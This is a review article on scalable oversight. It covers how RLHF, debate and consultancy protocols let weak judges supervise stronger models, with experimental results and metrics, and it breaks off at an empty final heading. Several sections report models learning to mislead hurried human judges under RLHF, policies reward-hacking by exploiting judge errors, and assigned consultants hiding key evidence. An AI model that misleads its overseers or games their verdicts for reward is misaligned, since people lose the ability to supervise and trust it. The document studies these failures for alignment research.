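# Measuring scalable oversight: judge accuracy and the behaviour of trained policies

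## From a judge's verdict to a trained model

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are better than their supervisors at the task, and the term also covers proposed methods for doing so. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define it as the ability to provide reliable supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. The best-known proposal is debate, in which two models argue against each other in front of a judge.

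### Where human feedback fails

Developers need such methods because they usually make language models useful through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the technique into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they let the language model generate answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores. The people comparing answers are the procedure's only check on truth, so it favours true answers only as far as those people can recognise them.

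How well human feedback can train a model depends on the task. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, point out that a person can label a photograph, so a model can learn to do it by imitation. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but people can see whether it did one, so their feedback is enough. With a large program or a long scientific report, a person may be unable either to do the work or to tell a sound result from a subtly broken one, so feedback rewards whatever looks right. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if annotators cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models to sound truthful, whether or not they are.

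Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF teaches models to mislead human judges. They gave people three minutes to check a model's answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program, and compared the model before and after RLHF. Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and people accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. But a later re-examination, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the training set-up, and a corrected rerun of one of the experiments did not support the original claims. The critics do accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. This evidence does not settle how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

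### Debate and consultancy

Scalable oversight methods try to give the judge, the person or weaker model whose verdict counts, enough help to get the verdict right. Suppose a tenant whose lease began in June asks whether it lets her move out the following March, and the judge has no time to read all 90 pages. In a debate, one model answers yes and quotes clause 14, which allows either side to leave on two months' notice. Its opponent answers no and quotes clause 31, which suspends clause 14 during the first year. The judge now only has to read those two clauses.

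In consultancy only one model speaks. Under assigned consultancy the experimenter tells it which answer to defend. Half the time this is the wrong answer, and the consultant quotes clause 14 but doesn't mention clause 31. Michael and colleagues designed this baseline as a worst-case variant of RLHF, in which the model is instructed to show the dishonesty that training might produce by accident. The comparison is harsh because a model trained with RLHF may well be right more than half the time. Under open consultancy, which Roger's post *Open consultancy* (2024) proposed, the model chooses its own answer and argues for it.

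Debate can also be run without assigned sides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses proposer-critic debates, in which a proposer gives a solution and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. Other experimenters instruct the critic to always attack the solution.

### Debate as a training procedure

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. In their game, two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and a model that repeatedly plays it against copies of itself learns whatever wins. The proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, honesty is the winning strategy in the long run, because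 an equally skilled opponent will expose anything else. After training, the game can stop once the agents have stated their answers.

An analogy from complexity theory shows how much such a game could extend what a weak judge can decide. Suppose the judge is a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that its running time stays manageable as questions grow. Alone, *H* can answer questions in the class P. If a model supplies evidence *x* for *H* to check, they can answer questions of the form "there is an *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*) holds", which make up the class NP. If an opponent can then choose any reply *y*, the form becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), so *x* wins only if *H* accepts it whatever the reply. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most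 theorists believe is much larger. Because the theorem assumes optimal play, it applies to players at the end of a successful training run and gives no guarantee for two untrained models prompted to disagree.

The machine experiment in the 2018 paper did not train any debaters. Its judge was a small image classifier that was given six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two players, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit, took turns revealing pixels. They chose the pixels by searching ahead through possible games with full access to the judge. The judge's accuracy was 59.4% on random pixels and 88.9% on pixels the players chose. Much of the later work also evaluates the judge's verdicts without using them to train a model, and the survey of earlier studies in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) lists only a few that used debate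 to train models.

### The training chain

The model being trained is called the policy. For each question *x*, it assigns a probability π(*y* | *x*) to every possible answer *y*. Training the policy on a judge's verdicts takes the following steps.

1. The policy samples several answers to each question.
2. The judge reads each answer, together with any debate about it, and gives a verdict.
3. The verdict either serves directly as the reward for that answer, or joins a set of labels on which developers train a reward model, which then scores new answers in the judge's place.
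4. The training algorithm changes the policy so that highly rewarded answers become more probable, and the cycle starts again.
5. When training ends, developers deploy the policy. Users see its answer, with no debate and no judge.

The lease question shows what a single update does. Suppose the policy samples four answers, two of them "no" (correct) and two "yes" (wrong). The judge accepts both correct answers and one of the wrong ones, because the critic overlooked clause 31. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75. A common rule pushes each answer's probability up or down according to the difference between its reward and that average. The accepted "yes" therefore gets the same push of +0.25 as each correct answer, and the rejected "yes" gets −0.75. The pushes on the two "yes" answers sum to −0.5, so the update still favours "no" even though the judge erred on one answer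 in four, but it also reinforces the way of writing "yes" that the judge accepted.

If the policy keeps finding errors in the judge or the reward model to exploit, it gains reward while its real quality stalls or falls, which is called reward hacking. A test of the judge before training can easily miss these errors, because the policy may not yet write the answers that will later fool the judge.

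Designs differ most at step 3. Direct judge reward requires a judge that can give verdicts as fast as training needs them, which in practice means another model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) query a frozen weaker model eight times about each answer and use the share of favourable votes as the reward. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

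People are too slow and too expensive to judge every answer during training, which is the main reason to use a reward model. Irving and colleagues planned to train one on human verdicts and let it judge most debates. They expected a fairly weak one to be enough, assuming that judging a debate is easier than taking part in it. Where people compare pairs of answers, developers commonly fit a score *r* such that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B equals σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Where people accept or reject single answers, the reward model can predict the chance of acceptance. In both cases it learns from a limited set of verdicts and then scores answers that no judge has read. Elasky and colleagues add that developers usually collect human labels in advance, so the labels can become a poorer match for the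 policy's answers as training changes the policy. If a model provides the labels instead, the policy can find inputs on which that model fails.

An experimenter can measure three parts of this chain: the verdict, the reward model and the policy. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer. For the reward model, one can check how well its scores predict the judge's verdicts, or the truth, on answers outside its training set. The policy outcome is the quality of the trained model's answers, marked against a standard not used in training.

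Wen and colleagues distinguish actual correctness, a hurried person's rating, and the automatic proxy that training optimises. Close agreement between two of these need not extend to the third. For programming, they built the proxy by hand instead of using a learned reward model, and rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest unit tests for the problem. The proxy's correlation with human ratings was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between human raters, while actual correctness correlated with the ratings at only 0.49. The proxy therefore imitated the judge well, but it would also reward any wrong program that passed those two tests.

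Full training is expensive, so researchers sometimes use best-of-N instead, sampling N answers and keeping the one that the judge or reward model scores highest. Bowman and colleagues did this with 20 samples of a model's reasoning on exam questions and raised accuracy from 61.9% to 65.6%, but the 20-sample version also had the model reason step by step, so selection may account for only part of the gain. Best-of-N does not change the policy, so it can select only answers that the policy already produces occasionally, whereas training can gradually move the policy to answers it would almost never have given at the start.

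### Two purposes of oversight

Which measurement matters most depends on the purpose of the oversight. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, distinguish a training method, which should make honesty the best policy for the model, from a mechanism for use at inference time, which should catch a model when it says something false or does something bad. A hospital that ran a debate over every machine diagnosis would care directly about judge accuracy, because it would act on the verdicts. A developer who trains a diagnostic model through debate discards the verdicts afterwards and needs to know whether the model now diagnoses better. It may do so even if the judge was often wrong, but training has failed if the model has learned to please the judge instead, even if the judge was accurate at the start of training.

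Judge accuracy still matters for training, since a model cannot learn the truth from verdicts unrelated to it. Elasky and colleagues, who study debate as a way of labelling rewards, treat accurate labels as one of several prerequisites in the safety argument for debate. That argument also requires that training converges, the policy explores widely enough, and the judge can cope with arguments too tangled to check. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that experiments have shown supervisors can become more accurate, but the aim is to train more accurate models. Michael attributes this gap partly to cost, and suggests that a competitive result would take investment on the scale of existing RLHF pipelines.

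### Sandwiching

Measuring either judge accuracy or policy outcome requires someone who knows the right answer, but scalable oversight targets questions where the overseer does not. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model's abilities lie between those of two groups of people, then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. Health advice was a leading example. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had absorbed a lot of medical knowledge and a lot of nonsense, and the challenge was for people without medical training to get consistently good advice from it. Cotra wanted the experts to take no part in the training process, not even by contributing data.

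Bowman and colleagues set this out as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts try to align the model until they are satisfied with it. Experts then examine the resulting model and compare it with one aligned under their own careful supervision. The outer loop improves the oversight method and repeats the inner loop. In this design, the final measurement is of the trained policy.

Their own experiment relaxed the design in two ways. Participants could chat with a fixed model but not train it, and an answer key replaced the experts. The tasks were exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit for each story question.

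| Who answers | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The gain is large, but participants saw the correct answer after each question, which no overseer of a superhuman system would, and the researchers excluded two of the ten participants because they did too well without help. Bowman and colleagues argue that success with a fixed model is nearly as good evidence as success in the full design, because developers could probably use the team's answers to update the model. That is plausible, but updating the model means running the training chain, with all its opportunities for reward hacking, and their experiment did not include that step.

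Later studies have kept the basic arrangement. Michael and colleagues describe theirs as a variant in which the human debaters have read a story and the judge has not. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who direct a model to build software that they could not fully specify or check, and measures success by the gap between what non-expert and expert supervision achieve. When an answer key replaces the experts, it must be kept out of the reward and hidden from the judge. Except in one reference run, Kenton and colleagues use correct answers only to evaluate their policy, not to reward it, because a developer who had such answers could train on them directly and would not need a judge.

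## Experiments that score the judge and train nothing

An experimenter with an answer key can stop after the second step of the training chain, running the debate and scoring the judge's verdict without training any model. These experiments take little compute, and the same questions can be used to test several protocols.

### Hidden stories

Nearly all the early experiments with language used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Bowman and colleagues also took their story questions from it. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues used it for two debate experiments with people as both debaters and judges, giving each debater one turn in one experiment and two in the other. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither experiment raised judge accuracy significantly. Elasky and colleagues count both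 among the evidence that debate helps less when the judge can see the passage.

Michael and colleagues had 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, take turns as debaters and judges. The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters, which the judge could not see. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers and what the debaters wrote. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software verified as genuine. In 91% of debates, judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

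After each round, the judge stated a new probability and either stopped or took a small penalty to continue. The final score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge continued. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1.

| Debaters | Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
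| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| People | Assigned consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Assigned consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

With human debaters, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04) and came within 8.5 points of the estimated ceiling. Judges were also scored under a rule that penalises long sessions and confident mistakes: a judge who gives the correct answer a probability of 5% loses more than four points. Because of these penalties, human debate was the only setting in which judges scored better than they would have by giving the answers equal probability at the start.

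Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing, partly because GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, more often than when it argued for the correct one (74%). The 80% judge accuracy with GPT-4 consultants is therefore partly a result of how poorly GPT-4 defended wrong answers.

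Michael and colleagues concluded from the judges' mistakes that as debaters and consultants become more skilled, judge accuracy should rise in debate and fall in consultancy. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a more skilled consultant should hide it better. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had missed useful evidence, which a more skilled debater should find. They note, though, that dishonest debaters would improve too. The comparison was also not a clean experiment, because the mix of participants shifted between conditions. Data collection began in February 2023, but consultancy was added only in June and GPT-4 in July.

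### More persuasive debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the prediction about skill using models as all the debaters. They kept the hidden stories and the two answers, ran three rounds, and told judges to trust only quotations that a program had matched to the text. GPT-4-Turbo was their best debater and is also the model judge in the table below. The 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

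| What the judge gets | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48% | 60% |
| Assigned consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | at least 89% (from QuALITY's own annotators) |

The performance gap recovered, a common summary of such figures, is the method's accuracy minus the baseline, divided by the upper reference minus the baseline. For the model judge, debate recovers (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 63% of the gap between having no help and reading the story. Consultancy recovers about 13%.

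Khan and colleagues used best-of-N on the arguments to vary persuasiveness. A debater wrote up to 32 versions of its next speech. A second model, which could not see the story, read each version as a judge would, and the version that most inclined it towards the debater's answer went into the transcript. Other debaters revised their speeches after criticism. Twenty debaters built in these ways from four models then met in a tournament, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Debater 1 beats debater 2 with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)), so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The ratings can be computed without an answer key because they depend only on which debater the judge believed.

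Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Persuasive debaters gained more when arguing for the correct answer than for the wrong one, and this held for three different model judges. In consultancy, however, the more often a consultant won the judge over, the less accurate the judge became. Best-of-N selects for the judge's approval just as a reward would, so this is about as close as an experiment without training comes to showing what training would do. But best-of-N applies only mild pressure, and developers had already trained these models towards honesty.

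Much of the benefit also came from the quotations. Judge accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not use verified quotes, and it was higher when they could only quote than when they could do both. So in these experiments debate works partly as a search tool, with each debater finding the passages that support their side and the judge learning what the story contains. But a person supervising a superhuman system may have all the relevant text and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

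### Judges who can see everything

Khan and colleagues also tested debate with no text hidden from the judge. With GPT-4 as both debaters and judge on ten standard benchmarks, debate beat the best ordinary single-model prompting method only on TruthfulQA. Arguments from GPT-4 debaters also did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, on MMLU exam questions. One explanation they offer is that a judge that can see the whole problem may rely on its own knowledge and disregard the debate.

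Kenton and colleagues examined this systematically in 2024, two years before the training study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and reduced each question to two answer options. In three tasks, they hid an article from the judge. Five others covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, with nothing hidden, and the ninth combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated before four judges: itself, the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5, and the much weaker Gemma 7B.

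Debate beat assigned consultancy across the tasks. Against the judge answering alone, it won clearly only where there was a hidden article, and even there Gemma gained nothing. Simply handing the judge the article worked better than any protocol. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, the result depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B did worse with debate than alone.
- GPT-3.5 did somewhat better (p = 0.037).
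- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse.

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, since Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. With those two judges, debate had a small benefit or none. When they read 12 logic debates that the strongest judge had got wrong, they found that 11 of the errors were mistakes in the judge's own logic, often made after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. They suspect that developers have tuned these models to answer questions, which makes judging a debate unfamiliar, and that training the judge might help.

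The same study included a variant in which the model chooses its side. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it prefers and the other must oppose it. The experimenters selected existing sessions in which a model's assigned answer matched the one it gave when asked directly. The model's direct answer was correct for 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images.

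In open consultancy, the judge was about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, where an opponent argued back, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also doubted a few more of the right ones. Even so, open debate did not produce higher overall accuracy. Open consultancy scored higher on hidden-article tasks. On the other tasks, the two scored about the same with the strongest judge, while weaker judges did better in consultancy.

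Accuracy can hide the improvement. Suppose 84 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts every answer is 84% accurate but provides no supervision, because no errors are caught. A judge who accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones is slightly less accurate, at 83.6%, despite catching 8 of the 16 errors.

### Macro-F1 on code and logic

Elasky and colleagues faced the same difficulty, because their proposers are right more often than not. They used macro-F1, which exposes the problem by averaging the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "wrong". For "correct", precision, *P*, is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, *R*, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high. The judge who accepts everything has an F1 of 0 for "wrong" and a macro-F1 of 0.46, while the judge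 who catches half the errors has a macro-F1 of 0.70.

The tasks were 976 programming problems, which hidden tests can mark, and the 120 puzzles in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver must infer a rule from examples and produce an exact grid of colours. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer. The baseline was open consultancy, because some researchers think assigned consultancy is too easy to beat. The table gives the share of tasks each model solves alone and the change in the judge's macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in points out of 100.

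| Debater / judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
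| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

With a simpler judge prompt, the judge did better in consultancy, so the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable estimate, which makes the range across the three successful pairings about 7 to 16 points. For the other two pairings, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 3 to 5 points or more, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

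Macro-F1 can also be misleading, because it can rise just because the judge rejects more answers. On a set that is half right and half wrong, a judge who accepts answers at random scores 0.50 when accepting half of them but only about 0.40 when accepting 90%. The error rates are evidence against this explanation for debate's gains here. In the three successful pairings, debate cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted (false acceptances) by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the share of correct answers that the judge rejected (false rejections) stayed roughly flat. A judge who had simply become more negative would have rejected more correct answers too. The drop in false acceptances also matters for training, because accepting a wrong answer reinforces it, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds reward.

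The pattern is less uniform in a shortened version of the experiment, which compares a judge who sees only the answer with one who also sees the critic's first assessment. With the assessment, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing accepted 35.0 points fewer wrong answers and 1.8 points more correct ones. For Gemini, the judge accepted 20.5 points fewer wrong answers and 12.3 points more correct ones. The Opus judge accepted 33.3 points more correct answers, but also 8.5 points more wrong ones. Without the assessment, Opus 4.5 too often rejected correct solutions that it could not have found itself, and the critic mostly corrected this.

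### When a critic helps

To explain why debate worked for three pairings and not for two, Elasky and colleagues propose that two conditions must both hold. First, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer; otherwise the judge has nothing to gain. Second, the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

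For gpt-oss the critic was slightly worse than the judge at this task, and for the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. A more obvious predictor, whether the strong model is better at checking answers than at producing them, failed because this was true in all five pairings, including the two where debate gave no benefit.

For the second condition, the experimenters reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own. In the successful pairings, 78% to 100% had, whatever the format. Adding a critic lowered the share from 67–82% to 16–31% with gpt-oss, and from 61–67% to 25–53% with the smaller Qwen pairing, because these judges often accepted the critic's opinion instead of checking for themselves.

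Results with a stronger judge support the first condition. When the experimenters replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model already serving as the critic, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.837 in debate. The advantage of debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because debate had been giving the weaker judge an ability that the stronger judge already had.

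Five pairings are very few for testing a rule with two conditions. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the data are not enough to tell whether either would be enough alone. The three successful pairings were also the most capable and included every logic pairing, so general ability or the type of task could explain the split equally well. Elasky and colleagues call the rule a hypothesis that their data support. Anyone planning to use debate for labelling can at least test it on their own models first with little effort.

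Rebuttals added nothing in the successful pairings. Judges who saw only the critic's first assessment reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A second consultant did not substitute for a critic. On the larger Qwen pairing, it raised macro-F1 only from 0.695 to 0.717 (p = 0.24). Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three, and Khan and colleagues got their best results with model judges after one or two rounds. These results don't fit well with the theory, in which additional turns extend what the judge can decide from NP towards PSPACE. Perhaps models have to be trained to debate before they use the extra turns well.

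### People who know the model is usually right

In most of these studies the judge starts at even odds, but real overseers usually know that the model is good, and often know what it has answered. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people in that position in two experiments. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and chose questions on surgery, law and the constructed language Lojban so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them.

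In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, before and after a conversation with the model. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model every time (p = 0.007). Half of the participants had first read model-written arguments for both answers, a sort of one-round debate. This made no significant difference overall (73% against 69%), but in an exploratory analysis these participants did better on the questions where the model was wrong. Kenton and colleagues had seen the same pattern with model judges in open debate.

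In the second experiment, people had more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer and argument from GPT-4, a setup called open consultancy, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. Neither group did better than it would have by always accepting GPT-4's answer. Ten other people worked without AI and also averaged 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 freelancers.

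Research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in which people who expect the model to be right treat support for any one of its claims as support for its conclusion. Offering the second wave of participants a bonus of $15 per correct answer did not remove the effect. The protocols were simple, and experts judged only about 40% of the model's research questions likely to help, so a full debate might do better. At the time of writing, however, the team knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any protocol had beaten open consultancy.

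They also reanalysed the exam-question data of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants had outscored the model. Participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly. This fits a simple strategy of answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest, which works only while people know things the model does not.

### Verdicts as a proxy for training

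None of these experiments shows what a model would learn from the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues say they measure judge accuracy without training as "a proxy for the utility of a scalable oversight protocol as a training signal". They add that a full test would train the debaters on the judge's verdicts, and that they would hope to see both judge accuracy and the debaters' skill at the task improve.

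These experiments can overstate or understate how well a protocol would work in training. Khan and colleagues found that models told to defend a wrong answer often concede. If they conceded every time, the judge would score 100%, but that would be no evidence for the protocol, because a model trained to win would soon stop conceding. Khan and colleagues therefore advise tuning debaters for persuasiveness rather than judge accuracy. Conversely, a protocol that looks useless with prompted models might improve once training teaches the debaters to answer each other's points. Results from best-of-N selection are mixed. It raised judge accuracy when Khan and colleagues tested it on stories hidden from the judge, but selecting the best of four speeches brought no clear gain across the nine tasks of Kenton and colleagues, who call that a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method.

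Judge accuracy is the right target for a person deciding whether to accept a particular answer, as in the hospital example. They can also decline to decide. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' study stated their confidence in each verdict. Setting aside debate verdicts with confidence below 75% left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. The other questions could go to an expert.

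Even then, the figure's practical meaning depends on how often the model being judged is right. Suppose a judge accepts 88% of right answers and rejects 88% of wrong ones, and the model is right 95% of the time. Following the judge's verdicts gives 88% accuracy, which is worse than the 95% from accepting every answer. But the answers the judge accepts are right more than 99% of the time, although it rejects about one answer in six. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and on who can deal with the rejected answers.

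## Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

A judge can be accurate simply because the model is usually right. Sudhir and colleagues give an extreme example, a hypothetical protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model freely chooses an answer and the judge assigns it a probability of 100%. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to argue for on a sample of school mathematics questions, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. A judge following OpenTrust would therefore have been more than 90% accurate, and a weak judge following a debate may well do worse. Yet OpenTrust provides no oversight. If the model began to lie, the judge would believe it, and a developer who used the verdicts as rewards would reward true and false answers equally.

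Sudhir and colleagues conclude that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for alignment because it mixes how honest today's models are with how strongly a protocol rewards honesty.

### The dispute over consultancy

Assigning answers by coin toss stops a consultant's existing honesty from inflating the judge's accuracy, but it makes consultancy easy to beat, because half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. Sudhir and colleagues say that finding debate better than assigned consultancy amounts to finding that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also call assigned consultancy a weak baseline, even though debate's win over it was their most consistent result. An unaided judge is no better as a baseline when the debaters have a text that the judge lacks, since almost any protocol that passes on information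 from the text will win.

Roger's case for open consultancy starts from how training would work. In *Open consultancy*, the expert model picks a side, and its reward is a non-expert's estimate of the chance that this side is correct. After training, the overseer takes the side the expert picks as the answer. This step matches OpenTrust, except that training has taught the expert to pick the side it can argue most convincingly.

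In *Open consultancy*, the side the expert chooses depends on how convincing it can make the correct answer (*c*<sub>c</sub>) and the incorrect one (*c*<sub>i</sub>). An expert that knows both values and wants reward picks the correct answer whenever *c*<sub>c</sub> > *c*<sub>i</sub>, even if it would rather deceive. In assigned consultancy, the judge needs the same inequality just to beat chance, and to be right every time it must also know how convincing a correct argument should be.

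In one of Roger's toy models, a poor judge can still provide a good incentive. Suppose the convincingness of a correct argument is normally distributed with mean ε and standard deviation σ, and that of an incorrect argument has mean −ε and the same standard deviation. The judge in a debate compares one noisy draw from each distribution, so if σ is ten times ε, the judge is right only about 56% of the time. But an expert that cannot predict the noise gets the most reward on average by always arguing for the truth.

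This advantage comes from training and is not specific to consultancy. In the comments on *Open consultancy*, a researcher from the earlier debate experiments pointed out that a model trained through debate would also choose the answer most likely to win, and Roger agreed. The same researcher defended the coin toss for measuring what a judge learns, though not for getting answers. If the consultant is known to be right 90% of the time, the judge can score 90% by deferring to it, which makes it hard to see whether one form of supervision is more informative than another.

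The argument for open consultancy fails when the false side is at least as convincing as the true one. If the two are equally convincing, an expert that wants to mislead can make the judge get every such question wrong, while under assigned consultancy the judge would still get half right. Roger replies that an overseer who knew this about a question should decide it at random. Akbir Khan, lead author of the study of persuasive debaters, doubts that truth has any reliable advantage in consultancy. A non-expert might accept a plausible argument that √3 is rational and also accept one that it is irrational, and would be forced to choose only when comparing the two in a debate. Roger concedes that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very capable models, but says it is unclear on which tasks and at what point this would begin to matter.

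Roger also gave a 70% chance that open consultancy, with a trained expert, would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on the QuALITY stories, and a 50% chance that it would do so on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Experiments with prompted models do not test these predictions. When Elasky and colleagues use open consultancy as a baseline, their proposer has not been trained against the judge, so its choice of answer reflects its existing abilities and honesty. Because such results depend on how current models behave, and future ones may behave differently, Sudhir and colleagues reject open consultancy too as a basis for comparing protocols.

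### The agent score difference

Their alternative avoids any assumption about which side the model, or agent, would choose. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on a question with one true and one false answer. In one run the agent argues for the true answer, and *T* is the probability that the judge then gives to that answer. In the other run it argues for the false answer, and *F* is the probability that the judge then gives to the false answer. The agent score difference (ASD) is

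ASD = log *T* − log *F*.

If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A positive value means that the agent earns more by telling the truth than by lying. Roger's argument depends on this inequality, and experimenters can measure it with the ASD.

*T* and *F* do not have to add up to 1, because they come from two separate conversations. They do add up to 1 in a debate where two identical debaters speak simultaneously. Whichever debater counts as the agent, its opponent takes the other side, so the judge reads the same transcript in both runs and *F* = 1 − *T*. The ASD is then log(*T* / (1 − *T*)), which increases with the judge's probability for the correct answer, so scoring the agent is equivalent to scoring the judge in this kind of debate.

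In consultancy, judge accuracy can change while the ASD stays the same. The same judge, with *T* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.6, always sides with the consultant if it picks whichever answer seems more likely. It is therefore 50% accurate under assigned consultancy, and 90% accurate under open consultancy with a model that picks the right answer 90% of the time. The reward for honesty is the same in both cases, with an ASD of 0.29.

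Sudhir and colleagues also model how an agent might respond to the incentive. They suppose that it argues for the truth with probability

*q* = e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β)),

where a smaller β means that the agent follows its reward more closely. With an ASD of 0.29 and β = 1, the agent tells the truth 57% of the time. With β = 0.1 it does so 95% of the time. Even a small advantage for truth can thus produce a mostly honest agent, provided that *T* and *F* stay where they are while the agent adapts.

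### A demonstration on school mathematics

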